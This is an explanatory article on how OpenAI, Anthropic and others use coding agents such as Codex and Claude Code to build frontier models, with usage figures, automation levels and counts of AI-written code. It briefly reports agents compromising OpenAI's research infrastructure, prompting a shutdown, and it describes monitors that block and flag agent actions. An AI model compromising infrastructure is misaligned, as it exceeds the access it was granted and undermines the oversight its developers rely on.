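# The use of AI coding agents to build frontier AI models

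## Coding agents and the work of building a frontier model

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, writes code, runs commands and corrects itself to complete a task set by a person. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, which began as a code editor. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their day, use these agents in their own engineering, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

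Coding agents grew out of simpler tools such as GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, which suggested the next line or function for a programmer to accept or ignore. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes the change since then as a move from code generation to delegated execution. An agent takes on a problem in a whole repository (a project's code files and their history) and returns a finished change. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in early 2025, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April.

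### One request, from prompt to review

Suppose an engineer at an AI company maintains a data filter, a script that discards web pages too poor to train a model on. Since a recent change, the filter has also been discarding good pages of source code, and two of its automatic tests fail. The engineer opens a coding agent and types, "Find out why the filter's tests fail, and fix it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex adds to that line before sending it to the model: general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, the team's standing instructions and the current directory. All of this goes to the model as a single prompt. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. The model cannot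 run the command itself, so the program around it does, then adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message and no tool call.

The rounds for the broken filter might go much like the worked example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model asks to run the test suite, and the output shows which two tests fail. It then finds and reads the relevant source files. On a bigger job it would draw up a plan at this point. Codex has a tool for keeping a plan, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes one without editing any source files. Here the tests fail because a rule meant to catch spam counts brackets, and source code is full of them. The model edits the rule and runs the tests again. The two tests pass, but a third now fails because real spam is getting through. That error goes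 into the prompt like any other output, the model narrows its edit, and all the tests pass. The agent writes a closing message and, if the engineer wants it, commits the change (records it in the project's history). A person would normally read through the change before it joins the code that everyone shares.

The loop catches only mistakes that a command can expose. If nobody had written a test for spam, the model's first edit would have looked like a success, and the reviewer would have had to catch the fault. This limitation matters more in building models than in most software, because a bad data filter seldom crashes anything and instead produces a slightly worse model some weeks later.

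Long tasks are the other weak point. Each round sends the whole conversation so far back to the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A task with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and Codex and Claude Code then compress the conversation and continue. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

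### Model, harness and editor

The product can be divided into three layers. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, files, memory and permissions. The editor is whatever the person looks at and types into, which may be an ordinary code editor, a terminal window, a desktop app or a Slack channel. Claude Code runs the same loop in each. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the Codex product, made the same distinction between model and harness in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, telling Kahn (2026) that an agent consists of the model and the harness that lets it reach and change a user's files. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the harness's tasks include running commands, collecting their output, managing permissions and determining when the loop is over.

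A coding agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. Bhati describes an early demonstration from Princeton University, where researchers assembled SWE-bench, a test made of 2,294 real bug reports and requests from twelve established Python projects. In 2023 no system could resolve more than about 2% of them. The same group then built SWE-agent, which gave a model commands designed for navigating a project, editing files and running tests. The success rate rose to 12.5% with the same underlying model. Today's agents score far higher, but the harness still affects how well they perform.

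A harness can also be used with a different model, at least in principle. Codex's code is public, and users can connect it to any model service that follows OpenAI's published interface, which is why InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls it model-agnostic. Switching models probably has drawbacks, though. Bolin notes that Codex ships with separate instructions for particular OpenAI models, and a different model would lack that tuning unless someone did it for that model too.

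Claude Code and Codex each come from a company that also trains the underlying model. Cursor's maker, a start-up called Anysphere, instead began by adding autocomplete and a chat window to Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, and reselling access to other companies' models. It later built an agent harness and then its own models, including Composer 2, which it trained on top of a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot had released for anyone to download. SpaceX, whose AI division trains the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August 2026.

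SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November 2026, though almost everything written about it so far uses the old name. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the app kept its harness. According to *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026), that harness now also runs SpaceX's separate terminal tool, which kept its own interface and can use models from Anthropic and Google. A user of the terminal tool may therefore now be using SpaceX's interface, Cursor's harness and an Anthropic model together.

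### The work of building a model, in six phases

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the network until it predicts text well. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The developer then tests the model and serves it, which means running it for users.

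*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts the work by kind of activity. Epoch AI considered sorting it by those stages but decided against it, because a job like writing code for an experiment turns up in every stage. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Its first task for computer researchers is roughly to solve problems involving hardware or software, which could describe nearly anything that happens in an AI lab. Epoch AI's replacement has more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI has since used it in *Research acceleration* (2026) to classify its own researchers' work with agents.

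*Decide* covers what to work on, what to continue, and where to send people and computing power. A typical decision is whether to try a post-training recipe that did well on a small model in an expensive run on a large one. Epoch AI treats such questions as matters of taste, and it divides these tasks into narrow categories because people disagree about them. *Design* turns an idea into a specification that lists which two versions to compare, how large a model to use, and what result would count as an improvement.

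*Build* produces code and datasets. Examples include the data filter and an evaluation script, which gives a model a few thousand questions and scores the answers. *Run* covers the work that begins once a system is switched on. Epoch AI divides it into monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. The typical emergency is a crash, in which one machine among thousands fails overnight and the training run stops. Somebody then has to find the faulty machine, remove it and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model.

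In the *analyse* phase, researchers work out what the results mean. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company, uses Codex to turn hunches about training data into interactive charts that reveal patterns. In the *communicate* phase, researchers pass on findings, feedback and decisions, for instance in a memo on what they learned from an experiment. Epoch AI suspects that this last task might disappear without anyone automating it, if AI systems find other ways to inform each other.

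Coding agents can help with much of the work of running and analysing experiments, as well as building, because they can run any command a person could type. For example, they can read the logs of a crashed run or plot the results of an experiment. Decisions are harder to check by running a command.

How much coding agents matter to building a frontier model therefore depends on where researchers spend their time. In an earlier study, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, participants described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation was slow. This suggests that coding agents could help with the slow part. But OpenAI cautions that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop, and that as agents speed up some tasks, those that are hard to automate take a larger share of researchers' effort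 and become the bottleneck.

### Automation levels

An agent can help with a task without taking it over, so Epoch AI also rates every task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. Automation levels AL0 to AL5 follow that rubric. The table gives a hypothetical example of each level, all based on the training run that crashed overnight.

| Level | What the AI contributes | The crashed training run |
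|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The engineer on call reads the logs and restarts the run by hand. |
| AL1 | An occasional convenience, such as a lookup | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error code means. |
| AL2 | A real speed-up on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | The agent boils the logs down to a page. The engineer finds the cause and makes the repair. |
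| AL3 | Large chunks of the work under close direction | The engineer has the agent search the logs, then draft a repair, then write a test, and decides at each point what to do next. |
| AL4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | The engineer asks the agent to get the run going again. The agent finds the bad machine, removes it and prepares the restart, which the engineer approves. |
| AL5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run before anyone has asked. |

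The step from AL4 to AL5 is bigger than it may seem, because at AL4 a person still has to notice that something needs doing and ask for it. The level also depends on permissions. Claude Code can stop for approval before every file edit and shell command, or it can run with a second program that reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The same model in the same harness may therefore work at different levels for two engineers.

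Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and it drew up the task list from brainstorming and a literature review. Averaging the ratings would not give the share of engineering that agents do, because a task that takes one afternoon a year would count as much as one that takes every morning. Developers can also report on themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, along with two others on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

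### Own tools, rival tools and three forms of dependence

Own-tool use means that a developer builds its models with its own agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI does with Codex. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. Rival-tool use means that a developer builds its models with a competitor's agent, or with an agent that runs on a competitor's model.

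This distinction is harder to apply when different companies supply the layers of a tool. If a SpaceX engineer worked on the next Grok in Grok Build with one of Anthropic's models selected, that would be rival-tool use, even though SpaceX owns both the editor and the harness. The product's brand is therefore a poor guide to dependence, which has to be judged by who supplies each layer.

Dependence can mean three things. It is operational when a team would work more slowly or stop if the vendor withdrew the tool, raised its price or let its quality decline. Cursor's users faced this risk when OpenAI set 12 November 2026 as the date on which they would lose access to its models. OpenAI then extended access without announcing a new end date, AlternativeTo reports. The effect of such a loss depends on how quickly a team can use another model in the same harness or switch to another harness. Claude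 Code makes switching slightly easier because it can read project instructions that a team wrote for a different agent.

A team is contractually dependent on a vendor when its right to use a tool or the tool's output rests on terms the vendor sets and enforces. A clause barring customers from using an agent to develop a competing model would make a team dependent in this way, even if it could switch tools in an afternoon, because switching would not settle whether the team could use code the agent had already written.

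The remaining form is the inheritance of traits, in which behaviours, defects or knowledge pass from the agent's model into the new one. The most direct route is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as when an agent writes example answers and the developer trains on them. Code written by an agent can also pass on traits indirectly, without being used as training data. A data filter determines which pages the new model is trained on, and a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning determines which behaviour is rewarded. An agent that only replaces a failed machine has much less opportunity to pass on traits.

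These forms need not occur together. A team that downloads a rival's model and runs it on its own machines has little risk of losing access, but it may still be bound by a licence, and the model it builds may still inherit traits from the downloaded one. A company that uses its own agent avoids an outside vendor and its terms, but flaws in its current model can still pass to the next one through that agent, just as they could through a competitor's.

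## Usage records: what researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic give to agents

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that existing data on automated AI research, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice, and proposed other metrics to track it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures from their own records, which come closer than any benchmark to showing how their researchers use agents.

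Both sets of records cover companies using their own agents, so the figures cannot show how well a company would do with an agent rented from a rival. Each company also sells the product it is measuring, and OpenAI has reused one of its research figures in an essay about why customers will spend more on its products.

### Tokens, dollars and agent-hours

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of Codex users: people with personal accounts, organisations with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. All six authors work for OpenAI, two as paid contractors. The paper measures usage in output tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. As of 11 June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for organisations and 16.5% for individuals.

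The 99.8% is a share of the text that two AI products wrote, so it excludes anything people at OpenAI typed, decided or said in a meeting. Heavy users also account for most of that text. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the share for the average worker at just over 85%. Both numbers can be right. If an engineer generates a million tokens, all through Codex, and a recruiter generates a thousand, 700 of them through Codex, the average of their two shares is 85%, but Codex wrote more than 99.9% of their combined tokens.

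Agents also produce a lot of text because they write out commands, code and plans on every round of their loop, whereas a chatbot may answer in a paragraph. Only 17.3% of the organisations' active users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet it produced most of the organisations' tokens. Not all Codex use is delegated work. In the week before 11 June, about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, which suggests that people were often just asking it questions.

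Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. Its workers know the newest models well, can use them without limit, have their managers' support, and learn from one another how to use them. Many also work close to the systems under development. Some of this would hold at any company that trains frontier models, whichever agent it used, but a company that rents its agent would not have unlimited use because it pays for every token.

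Within OpenAI, use grew fastest among researchers. Their median use in June was 56 times what it had been the previous November, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. OpenAI later published two reports focused on its research organisation, the first on 6 September 2026 and the second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

According to the September report, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, daily use was more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects, and the logs cover most but not all agent use. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) puts the October median at $2,400, citing the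 November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that daily use among the heaviest users reached as much as $23,000.

These figures use list prices to convert different models' tokens into one unit, so they are not what OpenAI spends. The total rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model as well as when they delegate more. It still grew quickly, from $600 to $2,400 in about two months, which fits the rate estimated in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $2,400 a day and 250 working days a year, a rival paying list prices would spend about $600,000 per researcher per year to match the median OpenAI researcher's use.

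OpenAI also adds up the hours its agents run, converts them into eight-hour workdays and compares the total with its researchers' own working time. Before June 2026 the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour day. The count includes subagents, which an agent launches to handle parts of a job. In the November report the ratio was 5.7. The Rundown AI describes that as an elevenfold increase, which would put the starting point at about half an agent-workday. More than two-thirds of researchers now have at least four agents running at once at the busiest moment of an average day.

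Agent-hours measure the agent time that goes into research, not the results. If a researcher has four agents work on the same bug and keeps the best fix, the log includes all four agents' hours for one fix. A model that did the same jobs in half the time would halve the number of agent-hours.

Between the two reports, the dollar value of the median researcher's daily use roughly quadrupled, while the ratio of agent time to human time nearly doubled. The difference may be because the median researcher was catching up with the heavy users, who account for much of the total. Each hour of agent time may also now consume more tokens, or more expensive ones.

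### What the researchers delegate

For the September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure, which belongs to the build phase. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, so the agents' work had spread from building systems to keeping them running. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output.

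Token counts probably understate planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's flagship models, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in coming up with ideas. So agents have begun to contribute to the design phase, though a handful of recollections cannot show how much.

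OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for help with failed experiments less often, which is the clearest sign of a change in daily work. They used to ask in a large internal support channel or at office hours that several teams held. Posts in the channel have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Attendance at office hours has also fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Colleagues report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. This evidence is better than a token count in one respect, because it shows people doing less of something. It does not show that the agents' answers were as good as those colleagues would have given.

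Anthropic describes a more complete repair, of a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that pass data from one to the next). According to The Rundown AI's summary, Claude found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This looks like AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. The engineer only has to decide whether to deploy the fix, which may take a minute, but someone has to understand the fix well enough to make that decision.

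According to OpenAI, its researcher Aidan McLaughlin asked an agent for a website that would visualise an entire large training dataset. About an hour later, McLaughlin had a dashboard with a summary of each class of data and a way to click through to individual records. It made a pattern that had been hard to see obvious. The team went from asking whether the pattern existed to asking how to train on it, and new training techniques followed.

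OpenAI says the dashboard would normally have taken weeks, but without Codex the team would perhaps have made do with a few rough queries. Around 40% of the code McLaughlin had produced in the previous month was for web pages, a kind of programming that McLaughlin knew less well and would once have put off. If the team would not have built the dashboard by hand, counting it in a usage log as weeks of labour saved would include work that nobody would have done. The dashboard was still useful because it changed what the team trained on.

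### Success rates and human intervention

For its September report, OpenAI also had an AI classifier review researchers' sessions with agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length. However, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

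The November report gives rates for tasks that agents completed with nobody stepping in, which The Rundown AI sets out by length:

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A researcher who gave an agent a day's work in October could therefore expect the agent to finish it without help about one time in three. The overall success rate was presumably higher, because the table excludes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in.

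OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are compatible with that claim but make it look more modest, since they cover tasks of a day or less, and most of the longer ones still failed or needed help. The definition requires only that the system can do such tasks, not that it usually does, and "under human direction" allows a lot of intervention.

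The September analysis covers only tasks for which the classifier could find a definite outcome, so it probably overrepresents tasks whose success is easy to check. When a researcher asks an agent to make a failing test pass, for example, the session shows whether it worked. But checking an agent's explanation of why a new mixture of training data makes the model worse at French may require another training run.

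The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A likely reason is that checks involve reading logs and noticing what looks wrong, while inference code has to be correct and fast, often on particular chips.

With a spread this wide, the average success rate can rise even if no model has improved. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of training-run checks and complex inference tasks, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at those rates. If the researchers then learned from experience to make four-fifths of their requests checks, the average would rise to 68% with the same agent. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring runs made up a growing share of agents' output between January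 and August. The Rundown AI notes that the company acknowledges its task mix changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the improvement. The average could also understate improvement if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder problems of the same length.

The November report also includes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is a lot to give up for a tool that fails at most full-day tasks without help. It makes more sense if researchers value the many smaller jobs, or the longer ones that succeed with a little human guidance, but the trade was hypothetical.

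### Anthropic's automation index

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent. Anthropic has tried to measure all of its model development, including the work people do themselves. Its index, published in September 2026, uses Epoch AI's levels from AL0 to AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and what part AI plays, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level. The Rundown AI adds that the index weights tasks by human working time.

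AL4, the level at which Claude leads the work, accounted for about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. AI played a smaller part in the rest. Roughly two-thirds of the work, or a little more, was therefore at AL3, where a person still directs the agent closely, so the laboratory was far from automated.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months probably overstates how much the work changed. A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the model, or a team's decision to stop approving each step, could have moved them all up at once. The hours people spent on those tasks may have fallen much less sharply.

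The choice of rater is a more serious problem. Claude gathered the evidence about Claude's contribution, and another copy of Claude graded it. Using a separate copy keeps the first from grading its own report, but both may make the same mistakes, such as taking a plausible result for a finished one. Relying on written records could also make the human share look smaller than it is, because an agent leaves a record of everything it does, while an engineer who points out a flaw in conversation may leave none.

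One remedy would be for people who know the work to rate the automation level of a sample of the same tasks and compare their ratings with Claude's. Johnston and colleagues did a similar check on an easier question, whether their classifier had correctly sorted Codex users into developers, other knowledge workers and personal users. They compared its labels with the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees and found that it had classed more than 90% of the engineers as developers. Automation levels are harder to check because they have no equivalent of a job title to compare with. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor the index and other measures.

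Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, take the index as a sign that companies are increasingly handing important decisions to agents, including safety assessments and decisions to release a model. The 26% doesn't support this specific claim, because it covers tasks of every kind and can include repairing a broken pipeline as well as deciding on a release. The report itself finds that people still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. It has stronger evidence that companies are handing execution to agents, citing the AL3 figure and Claude's authorship of more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges.

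They also quote Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August. Like OpenAI's agent-hours, this measures activity. They quote another Anthropic figure, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the 30,000 includes waiting agents, far fewer were working at any given moment. The waiting also suggests that people's attention limits how much work the company gets from its agents, and that starting more of them would not help much unless each needed less supervision.

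Outsiders see very little of this activity. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system that checks actions in advance blocked about one in 47,000. Another system scans the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 go to a human reviewer. These checks look for dangerous behaviour. The figures presumably exclude engineers' reviews of their own agents' work, so they don't measure how carefully people check the code and data that go into the next model.

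### Experiments and computing power

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than tokens or agent-hours. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026 and in August reached the highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of Codex, which could plausibly have caused it, since an agent that writes the code for an experiment and monitors the run leaves the researcher free to start another.

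But OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew significantly over the same period, as the company points out. AI experiments need chips, so a team that receives twice as many can run twice as many experiments of the same size, with or without agents. It would help separate the two causes to know how many experiments researchers ran per unit of computing power, or to compare teams that had similar numbers of chips but used agents to different degrees. Even then, a count of experiments would give a test that settled an important question the same weight as one that nobody needed.

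Events that summer make the August record harder to interpret. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Researchers moved much of it to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the drop.

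Experiments per person reached a record high in August, a month in which OpenAI also restricted work on one of its most capable models. Some of the extra experiments may have been on models that mattered less to the next release. If so, the record is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI was approaching that release.

Progress has to show up in the finished models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Usage logs can show that agents did much more work over the same months, but not how much of such a gain came from the agents rather than from extra chips or people's own ideas.

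## Counts of AI-written code

Counts of merged code, meaning changes added to a company's shared code, measure results somewhat more closely than counts of tokens or agent-hours, because they exclude code that engineers discarded. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. An amended securities filing of 2 November put the share above 90% for September, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

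### How Anthropic assigns authorship

The 80% is a share of lines merged to production, the code that runs the company's live systems. It counts only lines that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines. Some of the remaining lines had no human author either, such as code that other programs generate automatically.

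A rough calculation supports the company on this. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people had typed the unattributed fifth of that code, each engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, before the agents arrived. That seems unlikely, given that one employee had written no code for about five months. AI probably wrote much of the unattributed fifth too.

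The starting figure is less reliable because, before Claude Code, staff copied snippets from a chatbot into their editors, and pasted lines probably look the same as typed ones in the records. Claude may therefore have written more than a few percent of the code in 2024, but pasting is too slow for these uncounted lines to explain much of the later rise.

When Anthropic's official figure for the share of its code written by Claude was 80%, its leaders were already citing 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. For example, suppose engineers merge 100,000 lines in a month, 80,000 of them written by Claude, and also run 150,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 98% of them written by Claude. Claude then wrote 80% of the merged code but about 91% of all the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the larger number in its headline and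 explains the difference in the text.

Neither count measures the work of building a model very well. The merged count includes the company's website and apps, which have little to do with training, and omits the script a researcher runs once to choose between two mixtures of training data. The wider count includes that script, but it is hard to say what else it should include, since even a single command that an agent runs to list files is code in a sense.

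### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, and added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* points out that this could mean either that AI wrote 80% of the lines OpenAI's engineers committed, or that it played some part in 80% of the coding, including work where it only suggested the end of a line. The article leans towards the second reading. Brockman had also said that in December 2025 models went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. This 80% describes what models can do, not the share of code they write.

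Google's figure is lower and older. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) reports that Anat Ashkenazi, Google's chief financial officer, put AI's share of the company's code at about half on an earnings call in February 2026. The share has probably risen since, because by April Google was tracking its employees' use of AI coding tools, running mandatory training sessions and requiring the tools for certain tasks. Such requirements can also raise the share without making anyone faster. The share of AI-written code behind Gemini may be different, since Google also maintains a search engine, a phone operating system and many other products.

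| Share | Numerator | Denominator | Date | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Lines written by Claude Code | One engineer's merged changes | December 2025 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code |
| About 90% | Code written by Claude Code | The code of Claude Code itself | January 2026 | Anthropic, through the press |
| 70% to 90% | AI-written code | All of Anthropic's code | January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson |
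| Over 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | Lines Anthropic merged to production | May 2026 | Anthropic, in its own essay |
| 90% or more | Code written by Claude | Anthropic's code, with scripts and experiments | By mid-2026 | Anthropic's leaders |
| Over 90% | Contributions by Claude | Anthropic's code repository | September 2026 | Anthropic, in a securities filing |
| About 80% | Code AI "is writing", undefined | OpenAI's code | Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman, president |
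| About half | Code made with AI, undefined | Google's code | February 2026 | Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief |
| About 30% | Code generated by AI | Microsoft's code | April 2025 | Satya Nadella, chief executive |

The table can't be used to rank the companies because only Anthropic has defined what it counts as AI-written code, and the dates span seventeen months in which the tools changed a great deal.

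### One engineer, one product, one company

The 100% figures come from individuals. In a December 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said he had merged 259 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) in a month, and that Claude Code had written every line. Line counts are also hard to interpret. Cherny's changes added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so the code grew by only 2,000 lines despite a month of heavy output.

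Cherny's team reported a slightly lower figure. Adam Wolff's talk *Engineering at AI Speed* says the Claude Code team used its own agent to ship 90% of its production code. This is about the most favourable case possible, since the team knows the agent better than anyone and has good reason to test it on its own code. Claude Code is the harness around the model, so the 90% doesn't include any of the code that trains the model.

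An Anthropic spokesperson said in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. The headline refers to particular engineers, including a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon who had also stopped writing code, and the article gives the company-wide range separately, further down. But Cherny had said that "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic was AI-generated too, so the confusion between individual and company-wide figures did not start with the press.

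Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) appeared in the same month as the spokesperson's range and gave a figure higher than that range. Android Authority contrasted Google's figure of half with Anthropic's "nearly all". Google's figure came from its finance chief's statement to investors, while Anthropic's was an impression from the head of a coding product. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) presented a disclosure about Anthropic's code as one about Claude's code. Readers could easily take the headline to mean that Claude had written 90% of its successor, but a model is mostly the product of training, and the company's code includes much that plays no part in training.

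### The 90% prediction

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

Six months later Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, omitted that qualification.

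About seven months after the prediction, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined whether it had come true, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, it concluded that AI was writing around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. Counting every script that had been at all useful would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90%. Redwood judged that the prediction had failed and thought 9 to 15 months was a more realistic timeline.

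That test was generous because it applied the prediction only to Anthropic. The Information took Amodei to mean all code and asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the prediction was clearly much further from coming true for all code than for Anthropic's.

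By Anthropic's own count, the share was above 80% after 14 months and above 90% after 18. Both figures are minimums, so the share may have passed 90% somewhat earlier. Amodei was therefore right about the direction but wrong about the timing, at least for Anthropic. The company has since published its number somewhere more official than an interview and said what it measured, as Redwood had asked.

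### Eight times as much code

Anthropic counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day to measure the amount of code produced, which a share of code can't show. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that it was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and 8 times in the quarter after that.

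The average covers everyone who has contributed code in the previous twelve months. If salespeople start making small changes with an agent, they are counted too and probably lower the average. The average also rises if occasional contributors stop coding, even though nobody has written more, but Kwa thinks this probably had little effect.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Its researchers' estimates were about half as large. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count. The count could still be inflated, because an agent may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and people may ask for things they would never have built themselves.

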